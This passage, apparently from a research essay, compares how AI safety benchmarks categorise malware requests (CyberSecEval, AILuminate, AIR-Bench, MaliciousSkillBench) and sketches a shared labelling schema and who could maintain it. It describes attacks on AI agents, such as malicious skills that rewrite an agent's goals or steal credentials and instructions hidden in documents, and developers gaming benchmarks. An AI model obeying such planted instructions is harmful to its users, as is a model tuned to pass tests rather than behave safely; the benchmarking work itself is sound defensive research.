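That respectable result suggests that sorting malware by type isn't hopeless. But these experts could read the whole program, while someone labelling a prompt sees only a short description of a program that doesn't exist yet. The difference between 0.74 and 0.876 also doesn't directly measure how much harder the task was, because the items and raters differed too.

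The team then used the experts' labels to test language models. It made the test easier by counting "trojan" and "backdoor" as the same answer, because their meanings are so close. Those two types made up 126 of the 200 programs, so a model that always answered "trojan" would have scored 63%. The best single model scored 71%, and the best combination of models scored 75%. Part of the problem was the list itself, since two of its largest categories were too similar to score separately.

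### Is coordination the remaining barrier?

Young and Moody end their recommendations by claiming that "the remaining barrier is coordination, not technique". This is plainly right for several of them, since anyone can add a licence, publish a contact address or give a dataset a version number, and the field would benefit if everyone did.

Coordination would also solve part of the category problem. Whether keyloggers belong under spyware or in their own category is largely a matter of convention, and so is how to classify ransomware that steals files. Young and Moody's screening shows that a written rule can settle such disputes. When they read the candidate benchmarks in full, they disagreed only about whether a benchmark tested refusal or safe coding, a question their inclusion criteria settled. But they had whole papers to consult, which a person labelling a single prompt does not.

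Other disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same list. Two people can accept the same definition of spyware and still differ over a request for monitoring software, because one assumes consent and the other doesn't. Resolving such disagreements requires deciding whether a category refers to function or stated purpose, writing rules for vague and overlapping requests, and checking that outsiders can apply them. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, so Young and Moody are right in that narrow sense, but it is technical work that nobody has done for the 22 categories.

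MITRE's experience with ATT&CK also counts against a purely organisational explanation. On its page introducing the design paper, MITRE attributes ATT&CK's reception to its basis in evidence about real threats and to the practical uses that drove its development. MITRE is describing its own success, but its account fits how defenders adopted the list.

The original objection is therefore too strong about purpose but roughly right about governance. A board can choose between two workable definitions, but voting won't make an unworkable one clear. A fairly inexpensive experiment would show how much of the barrier is coordination. Several people who didn't write the definitions could independently label the same few hundred prompts, first with the 22 categories and then with separate axes. Young and Moody's plan to have their five AI judges re-examine all thirteen benchmarks wouldn't answer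 this question, because that study is about the reliability of refusal labels.

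## Shared hazard lists already in use for testing AI models

Some AI safety tests already use a shared list of categories or one from another field, but none of these lists is meant mainly for sorting malware requests. The categories in Meta's CyberSecEval come from ATT&CK. AILuminate and AIR-Bench cover harmful requests of every kind, so malware is a small part of each. MaliciousSkillBench merges the labels of earlier security datasets, but it classifies malicious add-ons for AI agents rather than requests.

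### How CyberSecEval uses ATT&CK

Bhatt and colleagues used both of MITRE's lists in the first CyberSecEval, for different purposes. To test whether models write safe code, they wrote 189 rules that detect 50 types of weakness from CWE. To test whether models help attackers, they used ATT&CK. They built the 1,000 attack prompts in three steps:

1. Security engineers who specialise in attacks wrote fragments of sentences. Some were openings ("As a security tester"), some were requests ("write code that"), and some were actions based on ATT&CK, such as scanning a network for open ports.
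2. The team combined every opening with every request and every action.
3. A language model, Llama-70b-chat, rewrote the results to make them more varied and complex, which gave 100 prompts for each of the ten categories.

Each prompt's category came from its action fragment, so nobody had to classify the finished prompts. This avoids disagreement between labellers, but if a fragment is mislabelled, so is every prompt built from it. One of the paper's examples looks mislabelled, because it puts crawling websites for information about an organisation under execution, when this would count as reconnaissance in ATT&CK. The mistake may be only in the illustration.

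The wording of the fragments also makes it less clear what the test measures. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to test how models respond to openly malicious requests, but some fragments ask for "a benign example" of an attack or introduce the user as a researcher. A model that complies with these requests has not clearly done anything wrong.

The models complied with about half of the requests. They refused requests about evasion or execution most often, and were more helpful with reconnaissance and discovery, where the requests were more ambiguous. (One of the paper's summary points states the opposite, but it doesn't fit the results described below it.) Defenders scan networks too, so part of the difference between categories may come from how suspicious the action sounds.

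Ransomware is not the only common request that fits the ten categories badly or not at all.

| Request | Closest ATT&CK tactic | Category in CyberSecEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Impact | None |
| Cryptominer | Impact | None |
| Phishing email that delivers malware | Initial Access | None |
| Program that extracts saved passwords | Credential Access | None, though collection is close |
| Keylogger | Collection and Credential Access | Collection |
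| Worm | Lateral Movement, for the spreading | Lateral movement |

Four of the six requests do not fit properly in any of the benchmark's categories because the benchmark leaves out the ATT&CK tactics they belong to. Including all of ATT&CK's tactics would fix that. It would not fix the worm's category, which covers how the worm spreads but not what it does to each computer it reaches.

### What later versions kept

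Meta has kept the ATT&CK prompts in every CyberSecEval release and added other tests. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added the false refusal rate and tests of whether a model would misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets it run the programs it writes. The paper used five categories of its own for the interpreter tests, and the models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) still sent its attack prompts one at a time, without jailbreaks.

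CyberSecEval 4 came after the releases that Young and Moody reviewed. According to Meta, it still has the ATT&CK tests and also covers phishing aimed at particular people, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and autonomous attacks. The phishing tests partly fill a gap in the original ten categories, but they measure how persuasive a model is, so a model that refused to write any phishing messages and one that wrote clumsy ones could both score low.

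Other testers can run the same prompts through Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* takes the prompts from a fixed snapshot of Meta's code, so Meta can't change them without the testers noticing. The test has its own version numbers and a public list of changes, which mostly concern the software. For example, an April 2026 update fixed a fault that had turned some unreadable judgements into zeros.

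The results show that shared categories do little to make scores comparable if the scoring is unclear. In April 2026, Inspect Evals ran 23 of the 1,000 ATT&CK prompts on five models. Any answer that wouldn't help an attacker counts as safe, so the score isn't a refusal rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 65.2% because a judge found 8 of each model's answers malicious, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused 10 of the requests and GPT-5.4 had refused none. GPT-5.4 mini had the best score, 95.7%, and also refused nothing.

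With 23 prompts, each of the ten categories has two or three, which is far too few to compare models by category. Inspect Evals ran a small subset to save money. It estimated that the whole suite would cost $29 to $213 per model.

### AILuminate's twelve hazards

AILuminate's governance is the closest existing parallel to CWE's. MLCommons, a nonprofit, maintains the benchmark through a working group that anyone can join. Volunteers lead the group's workstreams, and members choose the hazards by consensus. Paid contractors make most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit, helped develop the benchmark.

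The list has twelve hazard categories, such as violent crimes, hate, privacy and defamation. Cybercrime is one of the examples under nonviolent crimes, alongside fraud, theft, drug offences and illegal weapons, rather than a separate category. A model that refused every request about drugs and none about ransomware could therefore get the same grade in this category as a model that did the reverse.

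The working group kept the list short because it wanted industry, researchers and regulators to adopt one standard internationally, and concluded that this required simple categories. CWE's builders started with a detailed list and later produced a short Top 25. AILuminate could start with its short list and later divide nonviolent crimes into narrower categories, but it would then need enough prompts to grade each one.

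AILuminate's definitions are more useful to copy than its categories because each definition describes both acceptable and unacceptable answers. For nonviolent crimes, a model may describe a crime or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Young and Moody's 22 malware categories don't include such descriptions. The AILuminate rule doesn't settle every case, since a detailed explanation of how ransomware spreads could count as information or as help, but it gives labellers a specific distinction to discuss.

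The working group also avoided some disputes about overlap. Each prompt gets one hazard category, but the people who judge an answer only decide whether it is unacceptable under any of the twelve, so they don't have to agree on which one. This makes the overall result more reliable but not the results for each category, because the category assigned to a prompt may still be debatable.

Two of the hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning that a tester can leave them out if the behaviour is acceptable in a particular product. A shared malware list could make some categories optional in the same way. A company that sells a model to penetration testers might reasonably leave out a category for exploit code and keep the one for ransomware.

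The trial version of the MLCommons benchmark, 0.5, identified thirteen hazards and tested seven of them, according to AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*. Version 1.0 has twelve and tests them all. MLCommons has since reused the twelve in a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks. Because both benchmarks use the same hazards and grading rules, MLCommons can measure how much a model's safety drops under attack. A shared malware list is supposed to allow this kind of comparison.

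There is less evidence that outsiders have adopted the MLCommons hazard list for their own tests. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons judged answers in the trial version with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that was adapted to the list. This shows that a developer's tool can work with a shared list, although MLCommons was using the tool for its own benchmark.

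AILuminate also makes results comparable by standardizing the prompts, judging and grading. Every system that takes the official test gets prompts from the same private set of 12,000, and the same combination of AI judges marks the answers. Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. "Good", for example, means between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference gave. Separate malware benchmarks that shared only a category list would still have different prompts, judges and scales.

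### Categories from laws and company policies

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) took its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies that tell companies or users what AI must not do. It collected 314 specific risks from these documents and grouped them into 45 broader categories, each drawn from at least one of the documents. The number of governments and companies involved gives the list some authority that a research team's own categories would lack.

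The AIR-Bench team then checked how well three earlier benchmarks covered its 45 broader categories and found that 21 appeared in at most one benchmark. Because AIR-Bench's list came from outside those benchmarks, the check could reveal categories that all three had missed. Young and Moody made a similar map for malware, but they had to build their list from the benchmarks they were mapping, so they couldn't find a kind of malware that every benchmark had missed.

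A list based on laws and policies goes out of date when those documents lag behind events. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that AIR-Bench acknowledges its categories need periodic updates but doesn't specify which risks might emerge outside the institutions it draws on. If attackers began asking models for a new kind of malware, such a list would have no category for it until a regulator or company named it. ATT&CK's editors can add a technique once they have evidence that attackers use it, whether or not anyone has banned it.

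Companies also write usage policies for a different purpose, which is to tell customers what is forbidden, and "don't create malware" does that in a few words. A company gains little from specifying whether a keylogger is spyware, because it forbids both.

Researchers who start from AI companies' policies have arrived at very different lists. HEx-PHI, one of the benchmarks that the AIR-Bench team examined, has 11 categories influenced by the policies of OpenAI and Meta. HarmBench, another, has seven, based on four companies' policies and on research into misuse. JailbreakBench has ten, following OpenAI's policies. Each research team chose its own level of detail, so these counts don't measure how far the companies disagree. A company policy can't simply be converted into benchmark categories, because two teams could start from the same document and still produce labels that don't match.

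Meta's CyberSecEval 4 also divides cyber misuse differently from the other lists. It separates help with attacks, interpreter abuse, phishing, exploiting vulnerabilities and autonomous operations, which are mostly different ways of testing a model. Ransomware could come up under help with attacks or autonomous operations, while AILuminate would put it under nonviolent crimes in both cases. A common list would have to let developers keep such test types and add a label for the kind of malware.

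### Lists of attacks on AI systems

MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base follows ATT&CK's format of tactics and techniques but covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or hiding instructions in a document it will read. Asking a chatbot for ransomware is outside that scope, because the person asking usually plans to attack someone else's computer and is using the chatbot as a tool.

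Benchmark makers could use ATLAS to name the jailbreak method when a user also has to get past the model's restrictions, because a jailbreak is an attack on the model. If a benchmark labels a request's form, purpose and function separately, ATLAS could help describe the form, but the purpose and function would need other labels. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes plans to expand the threat content available to defenders and speed up reporting on attackers who target AI.

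*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of attacks on AI agents, offers more practical lessons about merging categories. Agents can install "skills", which are packages of instructions that may include scripts and settings. A malicious skill might steal passwords or change the agent's goals. The benchmark combines 13 public collections of skills into one set for testing software that detects the malicious ones. The collections used different labels and some copied from others, so merging them posed a problem similar to the one Young and Moody faced.

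The team removed duplicates from 8,414 malicious records, which left 7,539. It removed another 34 because an identical skill was labelled harmless elsewhere. One source had labelled the same spreadsheet skill malicious in two records and benign in two others. The source's labels described the whole test, including the surroundings in which the agent used the skill, so the skill's text couldn't show why the labels differed. A request for monitoring software has the same problem if the benchmark's maker knows who will be monitored but leaves it out of the prompt.

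The team sorted the remaining 7,505 skills into 11 categories, and a skill could belong to several. The right-hand column below compares these categories with ATT&CK's current tactics and isn't part of the benchmark.

| Category | Skills | Closest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Execution or code delivery | 3,320 | Execution |
| Manipulation of instructions, goals or memory | 1,671 | None |
| Abuse of privileges, tools or authority | 1,013 | Privilege Escalation, in part |
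| Data exfiltration or disclosure | 355 | Exfiltration |
| Abuse of resources or availability | 330 | Impact |
| Credential access | 303 | Credential Access |
| Persistence or control | 249 | Persistence |
| Dependency or supply-chain abuse | 167 | Initial Access |
| Manipulation of integrity or output | 97 | Impact |
| Defense evasion or obfuscation | 34 | Stealth or Defense Impairment |
| Discovery or reconnaissance | 15 | Discovery or Reconnaissance |

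Most of the categories resemble ATT&CK's tactics, but only 87 of the skills came with ATT&CK labels, all from one source. These collections seem to use ATT&CK's vocabulary without including its labels. One category is still called "defense evasion", a name ATT&CK dropped about four months before the benchmark appeared in August 2026. The second-largest category has no equivalent tactic, because ATT&CK's tactics weren't written for attacks that work by giving a model new instructions.

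Wang and colleagues were stricter about merging labels than Young and Moody were. They assigned a category only if the original label clearly supported it, and never guessed from the skill's text. As a result, 2,522 skills, a third of the total, have no category. Under the same rule, most of AdvBench's prompts would have stayed unlabelled in Young and Moody's map. Visible gaps would be better than the map's estimates for calculating refusal rates by category.

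The 4,983 categorised skills have 7,554 labels, or about 1.5 each, so many skills count more than once in any comparison of categories. One collection, SkillTrustBench, also supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills in the largest category, malicious code delivery. If a detector did badly in that category, the cause might be how that collection was written and have little to do with malicious code delivery itself.

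This matters because detectors performed poorly on skills from unfamiliar sources. The best detector the team trained scored 0.932 out of 1 on sources included in its training data, but 0.665 on other sources. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills there, but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Prompts from different refusal benchmarks could differ in style just as much, and a shared category name would hide those differences.

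Benchmark makers could adopt MaliciousSkillBench's versioning rules more directly than any other part of it. The published set is frozen, so correcting a label or adding a source requires a new release. The old release stays available, and every reported result has to name the release it used. The team also kept each source's original label next to the new one, with a note of the evidence for it, so that anyone who disagrees with how the labels were merged can redo the merger. The benchmark is a few months old, so it is too early to know whether these guarantees will hold.

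### Evidence from real attackers who use AI

None of these lists is based on what people who want malware have asked AI models for. ATT&CK could supply some of that evidence, because MITRE has begun to record how attackers use AI. Version 19 included AI techniques, and MITRE added more "AI-focused and AI-enabled" ones in version 20. It also added a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A campaign entry describes a particular set of intrusions and links it to the techniques involved.

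The new techniques would make poor misuse categories by themselves, because "the attacker used an AI service" is true of every request in a refusal benchmark. PT Security's *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the attackers' underlying actions. The older techniques therefore describe what the attacker wanted done, and the AI techniques help researchers find the relevant cases.

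Suppose a public report shows that an intruder had a model write a script to extract passwords from a server. Labeling the case with the AI technique would record that a model helped, and adding the credential technique would record what it helped with. A benchmark maker could then write prompts for that purpose, knowing that at least one attacker had wanted it. Repeated cases in a category with few prompts would be a good reason to add more.

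There are currently too few documented cases of attackers using AI to base a list on. In April, MITRE recorded 56 campaigns in version 19 of Enterprise ATT&CK. Version 20 has 57, and most are unrelated to AI. Even when investigators know that an attacker used a chatbot, they may not know what the attacker typed.

The evidence is also skewed, because if a model refuses a request and the attacker gives up, there is no intrusion to report. ATT&CK would therefore tend to show the kinds of misuse that models fail to stop and miss those they reliably refuse. A benchmark needs both, because a newer model might comply with requests that older ones refused. AI developers could fill part of this gap from their own records of refused requests, but they would first have to agree on how to label those requests.

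## What a shared schema for malicious-code prompts would need

Nobody has yet written a schema with definitions that outsiders can apply to malicious-code prompts. The schema sketched here is an illustration that borrows most of its parts from CWE and ATT&CK. Its identifiers, thresholds and scores are invented.

### A sample entry

CyberSecEval 1 had no proper category for programs that extract saved passwords. An entry for them could look like this:

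| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MAL-0007 (permanent) |
| Name | Extraction of stored credentials |
| Definition | The prompt asks for software that finds login data already stored on a device and copies it |
| Includes | Login data in browsers, password managers, system files or memory; sending the copied login data elsewhere |
| Excludes | Recording passwords as someone types them; fake login pages; guessing passwords |
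| Evidence of misuse | By attackers: APT28 read login data from the memory of a Windows process. In requests to AI models: no case recorded yet |
| Related ATT&CK techniques | OS Credential Dumping; Credentials from Password Stores |
| Broader entry | MAL-0002, information theft |
| Mapping label | Allowed |
| Entry version | 1.0 |

The name describes the program's function, and separate fields record the prompt's stated purpose and form. The exclusions matter because keyloggers, phishing pages and password guessers also steal passwords, and each would need its own entry.

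The entry links to ATT&CK's techniques and not to its tactics, since most techniques kept their identifiers when MITRE split Defense Evasion.

### Classifying a prompt

Suppose a user has got hold of a colleague's laptop and asks for a script that collects the passwords saved in its browser and uploads them to a server. A labeller would work through the entry like this:

1. The script copies login data that is already on the device, which fits the definition of MAL-0007. None of the exclusions applies.
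2. The entry includes sending the login data elsewhere, so the upload doesn't need a second label. If the script also uploaded the colleague's documents, the prompt would get a second label for document theft, and each label would count as half a prompt.
3. The stated purpose is unauthorised access to someone else's data. The form is a request for code in one message, without a jailbreak.
4. The labeller records "MAL-0007, version 1.0" along with the purpose and form.

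If a penetration tester with written permission asked for the same script, only the purpose would change, and a benchmark maker could use the prompt to measure false refusals.

The vague request for "something to steal passwords" would go under the broader entry, MAL-0002. That entry's mapping label would be "allowed with review", and its notes would restrict it to vague requests like this one.

### Splitting an entry without losing old scores

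Suppose the editors later find that models treat browser passwords differently from passwords held by the operating system. In version 2.0 of the schema they add two narrower entries:

| Identifier | Change in schema 2.0 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| MAL-0007 | Same scope; label changes to "allowed with review"; entry version 1.1 | The prompt names neither location, or both |
| MAL-0031 | New, under MAL-0007 | Browsers and password managers |
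| MAL-0032 | New, under MAL-0007 | System files and memory |

One benchmark has 40 prompts with the old label. Its makers reread them and assign the new labels. If they kept each model's answers to individual prompts, they can recalculate the old results without running the models again.

| | Prompts | Older model refused | Newer model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAL-0031, browsers and password managers | 18 | 9 (50%) | 15 (83%) |
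| MAL-0032, system files and memory | 16 | 14 (88%) | 14 (88%) |
| MAL-0007, neither or both | 6 | 5 (83%) | 5 (83%) |
| Everything under MAL-0007 | 40 | 28 (70%) | 34 (85%) |

The bottom row can be compared with scores from before the split, because MAL-0007 still covers the same 40 prompts. The new entries show that the whole improvement came from browser passwords. To compare averages across versions, researchers would have to keep counting MAL-0007 as one category, since splitting a category changes an average that weights all categories equally.

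This works only if the scope of the old entry stays the same. If the editors want to move some of its prompts to an unrelated entry, they should retire MAL-0007 and issue a new number. ATT&CK's reuse of TA0005 for Stealth shows how confusing it can be to keep a number after its scope changes.

### Admitting new entries

MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells analysts who can't find a suitable weakness that they may have found a gap in CWE, and invites them to submit a new entry. Benchmark makers could likewise label a prompt "no entry" and send the editors a proposal. The editors would check three things:

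- **Evidence:** a public source shows that attackers use such programs, or an AI developer has documented requests for them.
- **Basis:** the entry describes what the program does, and its definition separates it from the nearest existing entries.
- **Supply:** at least 20 prompts exist, from at least two sets that different people wrote independently.

The minimum of 20 prompts follows Young and Moody, who did not calculate a confidence interval for agreement on any benchmark with fewer usable prompts. Requiring two sources guards against a category that reflects one team's writing style.

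Several of Young and Moody's 22 categories would need changes, though ransomware could probably stay as it is. The editors would move supply-chain attacks to a separate field that could apply to any program, and leave cryptographic-implementation bugs to CWE. They would have to define the firmware category by what the code does, such as altering a device's firmware, and find prompts for it from a source other than ASTRA.

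A strict supply rule could keep new threats off the list, because few people write prompts for a category that doesn't exist. The editors could therefore admit an entry provisionally if it met the first two conditions. The entry would have a permanent number, but researchers would leave it out of average scores until it had enough prompts.

### Testing whether labellers agree

According to Young and Moody, none of the thirteen benchmarks reports how well independent labellers agreed on its refusal labels. A shared schema should include a report of how well independent labellers agree on its categories.

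Five people who had not written the definitions and five AI models from different companies would independently label the same 300 prompts. The editors would calculate kappa separately for each category, treating every label as a yes or no to that category. If *p* is the share of all labels that are "yes", the agreement expected by chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The invented results below show why percentage agreement alone isn't enough.

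| Five people, 300 prompts | Stored credentials | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that all five put in the category | 20 | 2 |
| Prompts that four put there | 10 | 0 |
| Prompts that two put there | 10 | 10 |
| Prompts that one put there | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement between pairs of people | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80.9% | 94.8% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The percentages are equal because most of the 300 prompts clearly belong to neither category. But of the 22 prompts that anyone labelled "remote control", only two got that label from a majority. With a pass mark of 0.7, stored credentials would pass and remote control would fail. Any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, so the editors should publish the scores and their confidence intervals too.

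Kappa can also be misleadingly low, as it was for RMCBench, where nearly every label was "code". Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon* therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa for such benchmarks. The test sample for a shared schema would need plenty of prompts inside and outside each category.

AI labellers are cheap enough to repeat the test at every release, and some evidence suggests that their labels are stable. Young and Moody replaced all five judges that had labelled their first prompt bank and had the new judges relabel the same 3,133 prompts. The majority label stayed the same for 94.45% of the prompts. However, three of the five companies behind the new judges had also supplied judges for the first panel, and both panels chose only between "code" and "knowledge".

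Individual judges can disagree even when the majority verdict is stable. On the CySecBench prompts, kappa fell from 0.775 with the first panel to 0.664 with the second, although the prompts and instructions were the same. Whether a category passes could therefore depend on which models judge it.

The human labels should take priority. If people agree with each other but not with the models, the editors should keep the category and stop using those models to label it. If people disagree among themselves, the definition is inadequate even if the models agree with each other.

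AI labellers may also leave some prompts unlabelled. A company routing requests to one of Young and Moody's judges blocked 123 prompts under its content policy, including 115 of AdvBench's 520, so the kappa calculation excluded them. The editors would have to report missing labels by category, since filters could remove the most openly harmful prompts and leave an unrepresentative sample.

If a category failed, the editors would rewrite its definition and test it on new prompts before the next release. After a second failure, they would change its mapping label to "discouraged" and tell researchers to use the broader entry. The deadline would keep a faulty entry from lingering as CWE-391 did.

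### Who could run it

The schema's steward would need editors, steady funding, some independence from the companies whose models the benchmarks test, and information about real misuse, but no candidate has all four.

| Candidate | Relevant mandate | Funding | Neutrality | Access to misuse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Edits CWE and ATT&CK | US government for CWE; unclear for ATT&CK | Sells no AI models, but works closely with US agencies | Mostly public reports on attackers |
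| MLCommons | Maintains AILuminate's hazard list | Sponsors | AI developers take part in its working group | Depends on what members share |
| US testing centre | Evaluates models and writes guidance | $10 million a year | Close to the White House | Testing agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and provides the Inspect software | About eight times the US centre's budget | Independent of developers, but part of one government | Tests of developers' models |
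| Frontier Model Forum | Safety work among AI developers | Member companies | Members have a stake in the results | Members hold records of user requests |
| Academic consortium | Would have to create one | Grants | Fairly independent | Mostly published data |

MITRE has the most experience of editing such a list, and its staff could link entries to ATT&CK. But the schema would compete with MITRE's existing programmes for attention, and relying on a US government contract would expose it to the kind of funding scare CWE had in 2025.

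The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and part of NIST, is in a weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

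The publication problem goes back at least to June, when the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. It still publishes some work. NIST lists assessments of Chinese models released in June and August, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. But a steward must also be free to publish awkward results about domestic companies.

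NIST (2026) said in March that the centre's aims include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. That would make it hard for other countries to accept the centre as a neutral editor. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These concern national security, and access to models for testing doesn't by itself give the centre records of what users ask for.

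Another part of NIST already does similar editorial work. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with an index for citing individual attacks, and invited comments until 18 December. Like MITRE's ATLAS, the taxonomy covers attacks on AI, so it wouldn't supply categories for malware requests, but it shows that NIST can maintain a detailed public list.

The UK institute has more money and already provides software that testers use to run CyberSecEval. It could host the schema's files and run the agreement tests. But a change in government priorities could end that work, and the institute would have to persuade foreign developers that it wasn't writing British policy into the definitions.

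Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members can see which malicious requests their models receive and refuse, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats. But if the Forum edited the schema, companies could influence the categories that determine their own scores.

Academics would have less of a conflict of interest, and some already do comparable work. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a database in which the team has sorted more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks using five taxonomies. But universities would find it harder to promise a release every six months for ten years, because grants end and researchers move on.

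MLCommons looks like the best host for the schema. It already maintains a hazard list, test prompts and a grading system, and has tested 109 models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the organisations in its working group, along with many universities. MLCommons also works with India's technology trade association and with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency.

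Developers' involvement would still be a problem. MLCommons depends on sponsors and is asking for more funding. It could give final decisions on entries to a small group of editors who don't work for AI developers, and limit each organisation to one vote on other matters, as CWE does. Developers could report how many requests they receive in each category without handing over users' messages.

A separate funder would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently produce safety evaluations themselves or choose who does. Such a body could pay the schema's editors, but it does not exist yet.

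### Reasons to adopt it

Good categories wouldn't ensure that a benchmark gets used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. It points out that nothing ensured major models were tested on the available benchmarks.

Benchmark makers would mainly gain a larger audience, because a testing platform such as Inspect Evals could accept any benchmark with the schema's labels and combine its results with those of other benchmarks. Makers could keep their own categories and add the shared ones in another column, much as security companies added ATT&CK labels to their existing products. Small teams would also not have to write definitions from scratch.

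Developers have less to gain, since a breakdown by category can expose a weakness that an average hides. Customers could change that by asking for refusal rates by category, which would put developers that couldn't provide them at a disadvantage. MITRE's product evaluations put similar pressure on security vendors. The US government could be one such buyer, since NIST's centre has an agreement with its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

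Compliance is another possible reason. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents its jailbreak results as evidence for companies to use in risk assessments under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that already has to document its risks might welcome results it can reuse. But MLCommons is promoting its own benchmark, and the announcement doesn't show that auditors prefer such evidence.

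### Developers might train to the list

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and names misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the flaws of current benchmarks. A published list of malware categories could make gaming easier, because it would tell developers exactly which kinds of malware their models will be tested on.

Training a model to refuse requests for ransomware is good if it also learns to refuse unfamiliar malicious requests. But it may memorise the test prompts or learn to refuse only what is on the shared list. Keeping the test prompts private helps prevent memorisation. MLCommons publishes separate practice prompts so that it can keep the official test prompts private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a NIST evaluation platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*) also rely on data that developers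 can't see.

Private prompts don't solve the second problem, because the categories are still public. Testers could add a small set of malicious requests that fit no entry. If a model refused 90% of the listed kinds but only 60% of the others, its score on the list would overstate how often it refuses malicious requests outside it. Testers should also include harmless requests with similar functions, to catch a model that has learned to refuse, for example, anything about passwords.

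### Detailed entries might help attackers

MAL-0007 reveals very little to an attacker, who already knows that computers store passwords and can find far more detail in ATT&CK about how to extract them. The editors should still keep working code and full prompts out of the entries.

The prompts are more sensitive. Young and Moody require researchers to request access to their prompt bank and forbid them to use it for training systems that generate malware. They found that none of the thirteen benchmarks had a policy for removing harmful material. A shared schema could require any benchmark that uses its name to have such a policy.

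Results by category could be more useful to attackers than the category definitions, since the results show which model is most likely to help with a particular kind of malware. Testers could give a developer time to fix a serious weakness before publishing, as security researchers often do with vulnerabilities. Testers should set a deadline, or a developer could delay bad results indefinitely.

### The field might outgrow the schema

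New attack methods appear constantly, but many serve old functions. A program that copies saved passwords would stay in MAL-0007 whether a person or an AI agent ran it, and the difference would appear in the "form" field. Provisional entries and two releases a year should be enough for most new functions.

The bigger risk is that the editors would lack evidence of what people ask for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people on AI incidents, including misuse, and lists information sharing as an area for future work. Until developers share more, the schema would probably lag behind the requests they see.

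### Published mappings might be enough

Benchmark makers could keep their own categories and publish tables showing how these correspond across benchmarks. This would take less work than founding a new institution, and nobody would have to relabel a prompt where two categories matched exactly.

Eight of the thirteen benchmarks have their own malware categories. Mapping every pair directly would take 28 tables, while mapping each benchmark to a shared list would take eight. A shared list would therefore be useful even if the only goal were to map the benchmarks' categories to one another.

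Even with mappings, researchers would still have to read some prompts, because a table can't show which of MalwareBench's information theft prompts belong in MAL-0007. The tables would have to state whether each match was exact, broader, narrower or partial, and researchers should combine scores automatically only when the match was exact.

Mappings would be more useful between lists that are unlikely to merge. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building their own benchmark. They may have little interest in categories from an American organisation, but a careful mapping could still make some of the results comparable.

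The easiest way to start would be to write about ten entries, map the eight benchmarks to them, and have people relabel a few hundred prompts wherever the match was unclear. If most of the mappings were exact, a permanent steward would be hard to justify. If most were partial, the relabelled prompts would be the first test of the definitions.
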